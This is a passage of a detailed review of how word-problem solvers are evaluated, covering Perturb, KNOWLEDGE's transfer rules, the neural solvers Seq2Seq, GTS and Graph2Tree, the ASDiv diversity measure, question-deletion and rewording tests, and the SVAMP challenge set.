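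*The Gap of Semantic Parsing* concludes from this work that no earlier method was "really general and robust". The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, since Huang and colleagues left out ARIS, ALGES and Roy and Roth's 2015 solver because they handle a narrower range of problems. Their more limited finding was that SIM kept up with two statistical solvers on a large corpus. *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems* (Robaidek, Koncel-Kedziorski and Hajishirzi, 2018) later reported a similar result. On several large corpora, carefully tuned neural networks that choose from a list of known equations beat more sophisticated networks.

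### Perturb: the same story with another answer

Copying works only if similar problems have similar solutions. In their paper on declarative knowledge, Roy and Roth broke that link by having people edit the problems in AllArith so that the old expression was no longer correct. They made the new set, Perturb, as follows:

1. Take a problem from AllArith and change one operation in its expression. Addition and subtraction replace each other, and so do multiplication and division.
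2. Discard the new expression unless its value is greater than 1.
3. Show a crowd worker the original text and the new expression, and ask for the smallest edit that makes the expression correct. The worker may not add or remove any numbers.
4. Check the results by hand, and remove problems that do not fit the new expression or differ too much from the original.

An expression with two operations can produce two new problems. From (10 − 2) / 4, the first step yields (10 + 2) / 4 and (10 − 2) × 4. The whole procedure produced 661 problems. Together with the original 831, these form a corpus of 1,492 problems that Roy and Roth call Aggregate.

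In one pair, the edit only swaps two names. In the first version, Adam has 70 marbles and gives 27 to Sam, so Adam has 43 left. In the second, Sam gives 27 marbles to Adam, who now has 97.

The table compares cross-validation on AllArith with training on AllArith and testing on Perturb. The last column gives cross-validation on Aggregate. KAZB is called TEMPLATE in the paper, and KNOWLEDGE is the solver Roy and Roth introduce there. The AllArith scores are from the corrected version of the corpus.

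| Solver | Cross-validation on AllArith | Trained on AllArith, tested on Perturb | Transfer gap, points | Cross-validation on Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAZB (TEMPLATE) | 71.96% | 24.2% | 47.8 | 54.62% |
| LCA++ | 78.34% | 43.57% | 34.8 | 65.21% |
| UNITDEP | 79.67% | 46.29% | 33.4 | 69.9% |
| KNOWLEDGE | 77.86% | 65.66% | 12.2 | 73.32% |

KNOWLEDGE comes third on AllArith, 1.8 points behind UNITDEP, but first on Perturb by 19.4 points. As with ARIS and KAZB in 2014, ordinary cross-validation did not predict which solver's score would drop least. A shortage of training data can't explain the gaps, because the solvers had more training data for the Perturb test.

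### How KNOWLEDGE handles "gave"

KNOWLEDGE contains 31 hand-written rules for choosing an operation. Eighteen cover transfers of objects from one owner to another, seven cover explicit comparisons such as "4 more apples than", three cover units and rates, and three cover parts and wholes. For each pair of numbers, the solver picks one of these four groups and then a rule within it, which determines the operation.

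For transfers, the solver sorts verbs into five classes: having, getting, giving, constructing and destroying. It also works out who is the subject and who is the recipient. When the first verb is one of having and the second one of giving, two rules matter:

- If the person who has the first quantity is also the giver, subtract.
- If the person who has the first quantity is the recipient, add.

In both versions of the marble problem, the first quantity is Adam's 70. Adam is the giver in the first version, so one rule produces 70 − 27. He is the recipient in the second, so the other rule produces 70 + 27. The word "gave" alone does not determine the operation, because both rules require it.

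Another example has both kinds of transfer. Tim's cat had 6 kittens, he gave 3 to Jessica, and then Sara gave him 9. KNOWLEDGE can add the 6 and the 9 by the recipient rule. Its rules apply only to pairs of numbers, so it uses the 6 to represent this sum when comparing it with the 3. It then subtracts the 3 by the giver rule to get (6 + 9) − 3, or 12 kittens.

The solver still has to learn which rule to use. It gives each candidate expression y for a problem x the score

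Score(x, y) = Σ [w_k · φ_k(x, k) + w_r · φ_r(x, r)],

where the sum runs over the operations in y. For each operation, k is the group and r the rule that produced it, the φ terms are lists of features, and the w terms are weights learned in training. The training problems come with their expressions and with a note of which numbers are rates, but nobody marks which rule is correct. One feature is whether two names match. Others are single words near the numbers, so KNOWLEDGE could still learn some shortcuts.

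Roy and Roth list about ten verbs for each class, and the solver assigns any other verb to the class of the most similar verb on the list. Because these verb meanings do not come from AllArith, the solver cannot learn from a biased corpus that "give" means subtraction.

The other solvers had no such protection. After training on AllArith, all four solved the version in which Adam gives marbles away, but only KNOWLEDGE solved the one in which he receives them. After training on Aggregate, LCA++ and UNITDEP still failed when Adam received marbles. KAZB solved that version but now failed when Adam gave marbles away, so it seems to have replaced one guess with the other.

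### How much a single word gives away

Roy and Roth say that "give" occurs only with subtraction in AllArith. This may be slightly too strong, since AI2, one of AllArith's sources, includes an apparent exception, the problem in which Dan gives Sally 41 cards. But a solver can still benefit from a pattern with a few exceptions, and Roy and Roth also measured the bias across all words.

Their measure is entropy, which is low when a word near a number makes the operation easy to predict. For a word w it is

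H(w) = −Σ p(o | w) log p(o | w),

where p(o | w) is the share of nearby numbers that take part in operation o. If "gave" always goes with subtraction, its entropy is zero. If it goes with addition and subtraction equally often, its entropy is 1 (with logarithms to base 2). Roy and Roth average this value over all the numbers in a corpus and the words near them.

The average entropy was 0.34 for AllArith, 0.32 for Perturb and 0.54 for Aggregate, which combines the two. A single word is therefore a much weaker clue to the operation in Aggregate. Part of the rise occurs because a word found near only one number always has an entropy of zero, and combining a corpus with edited copies of itself leaves fewer such words. By this measure Perturb is just as biased as AllArith, but its bias must largely point the other way, since its problems use similar words with the opposite operations.

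### Is a test with only changed answers fair?

Because Perturb contains the edited copies without their originals, a solver that relies on AllArith's patterns can do worse there than by guessing. A solver that knows a one-step problem needs either addition or subtraction, and picks one at random, should solve about half the problems of this kind in Perturb. A solver that always subtracts when a problem contains "gave" will fail on every such problem that the edit changed from subtraction to addition. KAZB's 24.2% is good evidence that it depends on such patterns, but a poor estimate of how it would do on new worksheets, where some of the patterns would still hold.

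A solver could also do well on Perturb by taking the reverse shortcut, adding whenever a problem contained "gave", without knowing who received the marbles.

Training on AllArith makes Perturb even harder, because AllArith contains the original of every Perturb problem, with nearly the same text but a different solution. SIM would probably retrieve that original and copy the wrong template. Perturb therefore tests whether a solver can detect a small change in a familiar problem, rather than whether it can read problems from an unfamiliar source, which Hosseini and colleagues tested with IXL.

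A fairer estimate for ordinary use would include the original problems. Weighting each solver's AllArith and Perturb scores by the number of problems in each set gives KNOWLEDGE 72.5%, UNITDEP 64.9%, LCA++ 62.9% and KAZB 50.8%. This reduces KNOWLEDGE's lead from 19 points to about 8. In cross-validation on Aggregate, where solvers also train on edited problems, its lead is 3.4 points, which Roy and Roth report as statistically significant.

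The Aggregate scores also help show whether a solver's errors come from a lack of useful training examples or from the difficulty of the problems. Compared with the combined estimates, UNITDEP gains 5.0 points when edited problems are in its training data, and KNOWLEDGE gains 0.9. UNITDEP thus seems to have lacked some useful examples, while most of KNOWLEDGE's remaining errors are probably on problems that are hard for it. The comparison is rough because random folds often put an original problem in the training data and its edited copy in the test data, or the reverse, so Aggregate has some of the same traps as Perturb.

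KNOWLEDGE also had an advantage. The same researchers designed the solver and the test, and the solver's rules for givers and recipients distinguish the kind of cases that the edits create. This does not invalidate the result, since the rules are reasonable and any schoolchild knows them. But the result is weak evidence about performance on problems outside the four groups of rules. Those groups cover all but four of the problems in Roy and Roth's data, and the exceptions need formulas for area.

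KNOWLEDGE also has weaknesses that swapping operations does little to expose. In one problem, Sally has 39 baseball cards, 9 of them torn, and Sara buys 24. To find how many Sally has left, a solver must ignore the torn cards. KNOWLEDGE relies mainly on units to filter out irrelevant numbers, but all three numbers here count cards. Irrelevant numbers caused 26% of its errors, and misread rates, such as "earns $46 cleaning a home", caused another 26%. Crowd workers could not add numbers to a story, so Perturb has no new distractors of this kind.

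## 2017–2021: What high cross-validation scores on MAWPS and ASDiv hid

Misleading words caused KNOWLEDGE fewer errors because of its 31 handwritten rules. From 2017 on, many researchers turned to neural networks, which learn most of what they need from problems and their expressions. By 2020 the best networks solved more than four in five MAWPS problems in cross-validation. According to Patel and colleagues, many researchers considered elementary word problems solved and moved on to harder ones. But the older solvers had also scored near 80% on AllArith, and most of them did badly on edited versions of the problems.

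### Three neural solvers

Wang, Liu and Shi (2017), in *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems*, treated the task as translation from English or Chinese into equations. Their solver is a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) model. It first replaces the numbers with tokens in order of appearance, so Nina's stamps would give n1 = 9, n2 = 4 and n3 = 2. An encoder network turns the words into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder network then writes the equation from left to right, one symbol at a time (here n1, minus, n3). A few fixed rules block malformed equations, such as those with two operators in a row.

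Seq2Seq can write equations that never occurred in training, which KAZB could not, but it needs far more data. On Alg514, which has 514 problems, it solved at most 17.2%, while a copying solver much like SIM solved 70.1%. On Math23K, a corpus of 23,161 Chinese problems that Wang and colleagues collected for the purpose, Seq2Seq solved 58.1% and the copying solver 47.2%. Copying still helped on this larger corpus. A hybrid that copied when it found a close enough match and otherwise used Seq2Seq solved 64.7%, 6.6 points more than Seq2Seq alone.

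GTS, which Xie and Sun (2019), in *A Goal-Driven Tree-Structured Neural Model for Math Word Problems*, introduced, builds the expression as a tree from the top down. *Heterogeneous Line Graph Transformer for Math Word Problems* (2022), which reuses its decoder, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Turn the problem into a vector that stands for the goal.
2. Predict a symbol from the goal.
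3. If the symbol is a number, this branch is finished.
4. If it is an operator, create a left and a right sub-goal. Complete the left one first, and use the result when working on the right one.

For Isabel's bouquet problem, whose solution is (66 − 10) / 8, GTS would start with the division. The left sub-goal would produce the subtraction and then 66 and 10, and the right sub-goal would produce 8. We might call the left sub-goal "the flowers that are left", but that is our interpretation, since the goals are vectors.

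To predict a symbol, GTS has to decide which words matter for the current goal. It uses attention, a set of weights over the words that add up to 1. *Learning by Fixing* (2020) gives the weight of word i as

aᵢ = softmax(v · tanh(W[q, hᵢ])),

where q is the goal vector, hᵢ is the vector for word i, v and W are learned in training, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The decoder proved popular, and *Foundation of Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, calls it a foundation for many later solvers.

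In *Graph-to-Tree Learning for Solving Math Word Problems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) kept a decoder of this kind and changed the encoder. Their solver, Graph2Tree, adds two graphs to the text. One links each number to the words that describe it, including nearby nouns, verbs and adjectives, and uses "each", "every" and "per" to recognize rates. The other has an arrow from each number to every smaller one, because word problems rarely require subtracting a larger number from a smaller one.

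The arrows help in a problem that asks how long a person running 5 meters per second takes to catch someone who is 200 meters ahead and running 3 meters per second. GTS predicted 200 / (3 − 5), which is negative, while Graph2Tree predicted 200 / (5 − 3). Among wrong predictions of the right length on Math23K, Zhang and colleagues counted 27 errors in arithmetic order for GTS and 7 for Graph2Tree.

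### The scores

In Zhang and colleagues' five-fold cross-validation comparison on MAWPS, the 2017 Seq2Seq solver scored 59.5%, GTS 82.6% and Graph2Tree 83.7%. Patel and colleagues raised the scores further with word vectors from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. RoBERTa's vector for a word depends on the words around it. The table gives their five-fold scores in percent. "From scratch" means the solver learned its word vectors from the corpus alone.

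| Solver | MAWPS, from scratch | MAWPS, RoBERTa | ASDiv-A, from scratch | ASDiv-A, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 79.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 76.9 |
| GTS | 82.6 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.2 |
| Graph2Tree | 83.7 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| Most common template every time | 17.7 | – | 21.2 | – |

The word vectors made more difference than the design of the solver. With vectors trained from scratch, Graph2Tree scored 21.9 points higher than Seq2Seq on ASDiv-A, but with RoBERTa the gap shrank to 5.3 points. On MAWPS with RoBERTa, Graph2Tree scored only 0.2 points higher than GTS, a difference of about five problems, so these scores give little reason to prefer either.

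The neural solvers were also not clearly better than older ones until they used RoBERTa. Miao and colleagues reported 78% on ASDiv-A for UNITDEP, an older solver that checks units, slightly above the score for Graph2Tree trained from scratch.

### How ASDiv's authors measured repetition

To count the twins in AI2 and IL, Miao and colleagues used a measure of repetition. They also used it while collecting ASDiv, and removed or revised problems that were too similar to others. The measure first reduces words to their dictionary forms, drops common words such as "the", and replaces names and quantities with symbols. It then finds each problem's closest match among the others of the same type. The diversity of problem Pᵢ is

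LDᵢ = 1 − max [BLEU(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) + BLEU(Pⱼ, Pᵢ)] / 2,

where the maximum runs over all the other problems Pⱼ. BLEU is a similarity score from research on machine translation. For two texts of equal length it is

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of single words in one text that also occur in the other, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A problem with an identical twin has a diversity of 0, and a problem that shares no words with any other has a diversity of 1. The average over a corpus is its corpus lexicon diversity, or CLD.

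MathQA, a corpus of about 37,000 multiple-choice exam problems, provides an example. It contains 105 problems in which a train crosses a pole. Each gives the speed of the train and the time it takes, and asks for the length of the train. After the preparation, a typical one looks roughly like this:

> train run speed N1 km/hr cross pole N2 second length train

Any two such problems match completely, so their diversity is 0. Now suppose that a third problem has "pass" instead of "cross". Ten of its 11 words still match, as do 8 of 10 two-word sequences, 6 of 9 three-word sequences and 4 of 8 four-word sequences. This gives

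BLEU = (10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.70,

and a diversity of 0.30. A corpus of just these three problems would have a CLD of (0 + 0 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.10. A single synonym therefore raises the diversity of a problem considerably, though the arithmetic and the story stay the same.

The table shows how many problems have an exact match by this measure. The last column shows the result when each word is replaced by its part of speech.

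| Corpus | Problems with an identical twin | Problems with the same parts of speech as another |
|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 85% | 87% |
| IL | 28% | 54% |
| AI2 | 22% | 46% |
| SingleEq | 20% | 33% |
| ASDiv | None | 4% |

Miao and colleagues then cross-validated GTS on three sets of problems. One of them, MathQA-C, consists of 3,000 arithmetic problems from MathQA whose annotated formulas give the annotated answers.

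| Problems | CLD | GTS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MathQA-C | 0.08 | 86% |
| ASDiv-A | 0.50 | 68% |
| All of ASDiv | 0.49 | 36% |

"A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers" concludes that a corpus with low diversity exaggerates how good a solver is. The 18-point difference between MathQA-C and ASDiv-A fits this, since 82% of MathQA-C problems have a twin. But MathQA-C also has more than twice as many problems to train on, and it covers different topics. Testing GTS again after removing the twins from MathQA-C would have been a cleaner experiment. The further drop from 68% on ASDiv-A to 36% on the whole of ASDiv can't come from diversity, because the two are almost equally diverse. It comes mainly from problems that GTS was not built to solve.

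Comparing test problems only with training problems can also be misleading. In MathQA's official split, the test problems differ more from the training problems than in any other corpus Miao and colleagues examined, with a diversity of 0.85. But the test problems are similar to each other, with a diversity of only 0.27, compared with 0.57 in ASDiv-A. In an extreme case, a test set made of 300 copies of one unusual problem would be very different from the training data but would test only one problem.

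### Deleting the question

ASDiv-A has no identical problems, so a solver can't reach 82% by finding a match in its training data. It may still be able to guess the expression easily from part of the text. To test this, Patel and colleagues trained the three solvers on whole problems but removed the questions from the test problems. The problem about Nina's stamps, for example, would end after she gives 2 stamps to Omar. The solver must still produce an expression, which counts as correct only if it gives the answer to the missing question.

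They also divided the test problems into "Easy" ones, which a solver got right without the question, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The last two columns of the table show how often the same solver was right on each group when it had the whole problem. All three solvers used RoBERTa, and all scores are percentages.

| Solver and corpus | Question deleted | Easy, whole problem | Hard, whole problem |
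|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, MAWPS | 77.4 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| GTS, MAWPS | 76.2 | 92.6 | 71.7 |
| Graph2Tree, MAWPS | 77.7 | 93.4 | 71.0 |
| Seq2Seq, ASDiv-A | 58.7 | 91.3 | 56.1 |
| GTS, ASDiv-A | 60.7 | 91.6 | 65.3 |
| Graph2Tree, ASDiv-A | 64.4 | 92.8 | 63.3 |

When the question was removed from the test problems, Graph2Tree still solved 77.7% of MAWPS and 64.4% of ASDiv-A, far more than the 17.7% and 21.2% it would get by always choosing the most common template. Patel and colleagues conclude that the solvers rely on simple patterns in the body of the problem. They point out that similar experiments on other language tasks trained models on the incomplete texts, which forced the models to look for such patterns. These solvers learned the patterns even though they were trained on complete problems.

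But a person could also answer many of these problems without the question. If a box holds 10 apples, of which 6 are red and the rest are green, almost anyone would guess that the question is about the green apples. If Jack buys 5 radios and only 2 of them work, the question is probably how many don't. Nina's stamps are harder to guess, because the question could be about Nina, Omar or both. Patel and colleagues did not test people on the shortened problems, so we don't know how much better 77.7% is than sensible guessing. The result is strong evidence that the questions in these corpora are predictable, but by itself it is weak evidence that the solvers don't use them.

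There is also direct evidence that the solvers don't ignore the question. Deleting it lowered Graph2Tree's accuracy by 11.0 points on MAWPS and 17.8 on ASDiv-A. With the question included, Graph2Tree solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had failed without it.

Patel and colleagues emphasize that most of the solvers' success comes from the Easy problems. For Graph2Tree, these account for about 82% of the correct answers on MAWPS and 73% on ASDiv-A, partly because most of the problems are Easy. The Hard problems may also be harder for other reasons, such as containing more numbers. Given the whole problem, Graph2Tree solved 93.3% of ASDiv-A problems with two numbers but only 59.0% of those with three. Two numbers can form only a few expressions, so a guess without the question is also more likely to be right.

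The models probably got some of the Easy problems right by luck. Graph2Tree answered about 7% of the Easy problems in ASDiv-A correctly without the question but incorrectly with it. On MAWPS, Seq2Seq was equally accurate on Easy and Hard problems, which is odd if the Easy problems are the ones its shortcuts solve.

A better test of whether a solver ignores the question is to keep the story, change the question so that the answer changes, and see whether the solver's answer changes too. SVAMP contains many such problems, and Graph2Tree solved only 30.8% of SVAMP problems without the question.

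### Ignoring word order

If a solver relies mostly on a few telling words, word order should matter little. Patel and colleagues found one-word shortcuts in a network that ignores word order. The network is Seq2Seq with a simpler encoder, which processes each word separately and averages the results. With RoBERTa vectors that did not depend on the surrounding words, it solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A.

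The fairest comparison is between the versions trained from scratch, since the ordinary Seq2Seq had better RoBERTa vectors than the order-free network. From scratch, the order-free network solved 75.1% of MAWPS problems and 46.3% of ASDiv-A problems, 4.6 and 9.2 points less than Seq2Seq. Word order thus added little to the Seq2Seq scores on either corpus, even though it can change a problem's meaning, as in "Nina gave Omar" and "Omar gave Nina".

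The network may still have had information about the order of the numbers. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (Newcomb and Kalita, 2022) used the same Seq2Seq solver on a version of MAWPS that replaced the numbers with tokens, assigned in the order the numbers appear in the text. If the order-free network had such tokens too, it could have learned to subtract the later number from the earlier one. Some of its mistakes fit this. In one problem, the 5 games Mike had left after giving some away were mentioned before the 8 he started with, and the network predicted 5 − 8.

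The attention weights show which words the network used. In the problem where John delivers letters at "every" house, "every" had a weight of 1, so no other word had any influence through attention. Such weights are more informative here than in an ordinary Seq2Seq solver, where the vector for "every" also contains information about its neighbors. Other small edits caused similar mistakes:

- Sam earns 8 dollars at 2 dollars per lawn, and the network correctly divided to find the number of lawns. When Sam mowed 4 lawns and the question was about the money, it divided again and got 2 instead of 8.
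- The network correctly subtracted the 6 red apples from the 10 in the box. When the story added that each apple was either red or green, it divided 10 by 6.

Words like "each" and "every" are useful clues, and Graph2Tree uses them by design, but choosing the operation from these words alone is a mistake.

Newcomb and Kalita deleted whole classes of words from the test problems to see how much the ordinary Seq2Seq solver depends on particular words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

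| Words removed | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 71.6 |
| Verbs | 80.6 | 61.3 |
| Nouns | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Nouns and verbs | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Everything but the number tokens | 12.2 | 17.1 |

Newcomb and Kalita argue that removing nouns and verbs leaves too little to reason about. This is mostly right, but the remaining words can reveal the operation. In one problem, Virginia has some eggs and Amy takes some away. Without its nouns and verbs, the text still contains "away", and a person would probably also guess subtraction.

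Another experiment removed one word at a time from MAWPS problems, always the word that mattered least to the solver's confidence. For half of the problems it could solve, Seq2Seq stayed correct until more than 68% of the words were gone. In one problem, the task is to find how many cards Emily has after her father gives her more, and the text also mentions Bruce's apples. The solver was still correct when only "Bruce", "apples" and the three number tokens were left. It may add the first two numbers by default. However, the procedure picks the least harmful deletions, and the solver was very confident even when it was wrong. The experiment shows that the solver can do without most of the words, but not that it ignores them when they are present.

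### Moving the question and rewording the story

A problem with words deleted may be impossible for anyone to solve. Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) avoided this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* by rewriting problems without removing anything. They tested the three solvers, trained from scratch, on two kinds of rewriting.

Question reordering moves the question to the front of the problem and joins it to the rest with "given that". For example, the question of how many books Tim and Mike have together comes before "Tim has 5 books. Mike has 7 books". Sentence paraphrasing uses a language model to reword each sentence and discards any rewording that attaches a number to the wrong person or object. It then searches combinations of the remaining versions for one that makes the solver fail.

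| Solver and corpus | Original | Question moved to the front | Sentences paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, MAWPS | 53.0% | 18.2% | 10.5% |
| GTS, MAWPS | 82.6% | 32.3% | 22.7% |
| Graph2Tree, MAWPS | 83.7% | 35.6% | 25.5% |
| Seq2Seq, ASDiv-A | 54.5% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| GTS, ASDiv-A | 71.4% | 30.5% | 21.2% |
| Graph2Tree, ASDiv-A | 77.4% | 33.5% | 23.8% |

The original score for Seq2Seq on MAWPS is much lower than the 79.7% that Patel and colleagues obtained, and Kumar and colleagues don't explain why. The other original scores are the same as or close to those of Patel and colleagues.

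Graph2Tree's accuracy fell by 48.1 points on MAWPS and 43.9 on ASDiv-A when the question was moved to the start of each problem. These are large drops for a change that would hardly affect a schoolchild. Each problem has only one reordered version, so the researchers could not pick the versions on which a solver failed. Part of the drop may occur because some questions contain a number, so moving them changes the order of the number tokens. In one problem, Dennis stores 12 pencils, and the question is how many go in each box if there are 3 boxes. After the move, the 3 comes before the 12.

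The reordering result also makes it less likely that the solvers ignore the question. Graph2Tree solved 65.6% of MAWPS with the question at the front and 77.7% with no question, though the first result used word vectors from BERT and the second used those from RoBERTa, a similar language model. A question in an unfamiliar place seems to have been worse than none. The solvers seem to have learned to use questions only in their usual position in the training problems.

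*Practice Makes a Solver Perfect* (2022), by the same three researchers, reports scores on distorted problems under the label "QR". The text describes this test as dropping the question, but the table legend calls it question reordering. The Seq2Seq scores under this label, 77.4% and 58.7%, are identical to those that Patel and colleagues found after deleting the question, and far above the 18.2% and 17.5% for reordering in 2021, so they are almost certainly deletion scores. Anyone who took them for reordering scores would wrongly conclude that moving the question does little harm.

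The paraphrasing scores are lower still, but they measure worst-case performance, because a solver fails a problem if it gets any version wrong. Each sentence has up to seven rewordings plus the original, so a three-sentence problem can have up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 versions. A solver with an independent 1% chance of failing each version would get all 512 right only 0.6% of the time. Real failures are not independent, but the scores still don't show how accurate a solver would be on a worksheet written in someone else's words.

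Some of the paraphrases were also faulty. Human raters found that about 86% had the same equation as the original. One paraphrase changed "5 carnations and 5 roses" to "5 and 5 roses". Kumar and colleagues removed faulty examples by hand, but don't say whether they calculated the scores before or after. One example they list as valid is about a teacher who has 7 worksheets, grades 3 and receives 4 more. The solver predicted 7 + 3 − 4, which is wrong, for both the original and the paraphrase.

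Finally, Kumar and colleagues tried two remedies, BERT word vectors and training on rewritten problems. The table gives Graph2Tree's scores in percent.

| Corpus and rewriting | From scratch | Trained on rewritten problems too | BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS, question moved | 35.6 | 54.9 | 65.6 |
| ASDiv-A, question moved | 33.5 | 54.8 | 62.7 |
| MAWPS, paraphrased | 25.5 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
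| ASDiv-A, paraphrased | 23.8 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

The scores after training on rewritten problems are a kind of target-trained score. Moving the question does not change the arithmetic, so Graph2Tree had lost the 19 to 21 points it regained on reordered problems through poor transfer, not because those problems were harder. BERT helped even more, without any reordered problems in training. Much of Graph2Tree's weakness therefore came from too little exposure to general English, which a corpus of one or two thousand word problems could not provide.

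## 2021: SVAMP, a test set made by varying known problems

SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems) tests whether a solver keeps its solution when only the wording changes, such as when the question moves to the front, and adjusts its answer when the story changes. Patel and colleagues made it by varying 100 problems from ASDiv-A. They believed it was the first challenge set for word problems, though Roy and Roth had built Perturb on a similar principle in 2017.

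### Choosing the seed problems

Patel and colleagues took their seeds from ASDiv-A because it seemed cleaner and harder than MAWPS and has labels for problem type and grade. They chose them in four steps:

1. Sort the problems into addition (278), subtraction (362), multiplication (188) and division (176). Leave out types with fewer than 20 examples, and "difference" problems, whose expressions need an absolute value.
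2. Leave out problems of more than 40 words and problems that need more than one operation.
3. Turn each remaining problem into a vector with RoBERTa, and group similar problems into clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. Take the problem closest to the center of each cluster.

This gave 28 addition, 33 subtraction, 19 multiplication and 20 division problems. Each seed is typical of its cluster, so unusual seeds probably don't explain low scores on the variations.

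### Nine types of variation

The variations fall into three groups. The table shows one problem, slightly reworded, with a variation from each group.

| Version | Problem | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3. How many does Jack have now? | 8 − 3 |
| Question sensitivity | The story is the same, but the question is about Mary. | 5 + 3 |
| Reasoning ability | Mary gives Jack 3 pens. The question is still about Jack. | 8 + 3 |
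| Structural invariance | Jack gives Mary 3 pens. If he had 8 and she had 5 at first, how many does he have now? | 8 − 3 |

A solver that subtracts whenever someone gives something away will fail on the second and third versions. One that always subtracts a later number from an earlier one may fail on the last version, where the 3 comes before the 8.

Each group contains three types of variation:

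| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity | Same object, different structure | Ask how many more balloons Jake has than Allan, instead of their total |
| Question sensitivity | Different object, same structure | Ask for the number of boys in a school, instead of all pupils |
| Question sensitivity | Different object, different structure | Ask for oranges picked per day, instead of sacks after 6 days |
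| Reasoning ability | Add relevant information | Ryan studies for 3 days, instead of one |
| Reasoning ability | Change information | Dorothy owns the 142 pencils at the start, instead of Jack |
| Reasoning ability | Invert the operation | State how many oranges were used, and ask for the number of glasses of juice |
| Structural invariance | Add irrelevant information | Mention Dorothy's 50 pencils in a problem about Jack's |
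| Structural invariance | Change the order of objects | Put the 3 stones before the 8 marbles |
| Structural invariance | Change the order of phrases | Mention the 9 friends before the 27 crackers |

The researchers and some of their coworkers wrote the variations, whereas Roy and Roth had hired crowd workers for Perturb. They worked through the types in a fixed order and often varied a problem they had already varied, so the 1,000 problems in the final set have 1,676 type labels. In a trial with five seeds, different writers produced mostly the same problems. The team wrote 1,098 problems and removed 98 that needed more than two operations, because ASDiv-A has no such problems. An outside volunteer then checked the grammar and logic of the rest.

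Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had proposed a similar method for language tests in general. To build a contrast set, a test's creators make small edits to its items, usually edits that change the correct answer. They do this without looking at any particular model's mistakes, a rule Patel and colleagues also followed. But Gardner and colleagues take their originals from the test data, while SVAMP's seeds, like the originals of Perturb, are in the training data.

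Gardner and colleagues also count a model as consistent only if it is right on every item in a contrast set. SVAMP uses a much more lenient score, the average over all problems. Each seed has about ten variations, so a solver that gets 90% of problems right, with independent errors, would solve all ten for only 35% of the seeds. Even perfect consistency would not prove that a solver understands the stories, because nobody can write every possible edit.

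### Scores on SVAMP

Patel and colleagues trained the three solvers on the 3,591 problems in MAWPS and ASDiv-A combined, and tested them on SVAMP. The table gives accuracy in percent. The transfer gap is the difference between cross-validation accuracy on ASDiv-A and accuracy on SVAMP.

| Solver and word vectors | ASDiv-A, cross-validation | SVAMP | One operation | Two operations | Transfer gap, points |
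|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, from scratch | 55.5 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 20.3 | 31.3 |
| Seq2Seq, RoBERTa | 76.9 | 40.3 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| GTS, from scratch | 71.4 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 40.6 |
| GTS, RoBERTa | 81.2 | 41.0 | 44.6 | 29.7 | 40.2 |
| Graph2Tree, from scratch | 77.4 | 36.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| Graph2Tree, RoBERTa | 82.2 | 43.8 | 51.9 | 17.8 | 38.4 |

Every solver answered fewer than half of the problems correctly. Long calculations can't be the main reason for the low scores, because about three quarters of the problems need only one operation and the best solver still missed 48% of those. Accuracy also didn't follow the order in which children learn arithmetic. Graph2Tree with RoBERTa solved 65.3% of the division problems but only 36.8% of the addition problems.

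Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree rank the same on SVAMP as in cross-validation, unlike ARIS and KAZB in 2014 or KNOWLEDGE and UNITDEP in 2017. Those earlier comparisons were between solvers with more and less hand-written knowledge about stories. The three solvers tested on SVAMP all learn from the same examples with little such knowledge. They all lost 31 to 41 points, so cross-validation was a very poor guide to their accuracy on SVAMP.

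Graph2Tree's lead comes from the one-operation problems. On two-operation problems with RoBERTa, it scored 15.3 points below Seq2Seq, although its decoder builds expressions as trees. Patel and colleagues don't explain this. Graph2Tree may be biased toward short expressions, which would help when a third number is irrelevant but hurt when the solution needs all three.

### Wrong answers and wrong annotations

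Patel and colleagues list 12 simple problems that Graph2Tree got wrong. In one, a school has 34 girls and 841 boys, and the question is how many more boys than girls there are. Graph2Tree predicted 34 − 841, even though its number graph is meant to discourage subtracting a larger number from a smaller one. In another, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and Graph2Tree predicted 17 − 11 for the number Steven has.

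But two of the 12 predictions fit the text better than the annotated solutions. In one problem, Emily makes 18 necklaces and has 6 beads, and the question is how many beads each necklace needs. Graph2Tree predicted 6 / 18, which is what the text implies, while the annotation is 18 / 6. The annotators may have wanted a whole-number answer and overlooked what the numbers stood for. The other problem, about a mailman, has the same fault.

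The writers used templates with placeholders for the numbers, which may also explain some impossible stories. In *Calc svamp*, a copy of the set with each calculation spelled out, a waiter has 12 customers, loses some and then has 14. A farmer with 90 tomatoes picks 154 of them. At least eight of the first 70 problems are impossible in this way. Most still have only one plausible expression, but a solver loses marks on them if it has sensibly learned that people can't give away more than they have. A few problems have wrong answers. In one, Jack receives 3 emails in the afternoon and the question is how many he received in the afternoon, but the annotated answer is 1.

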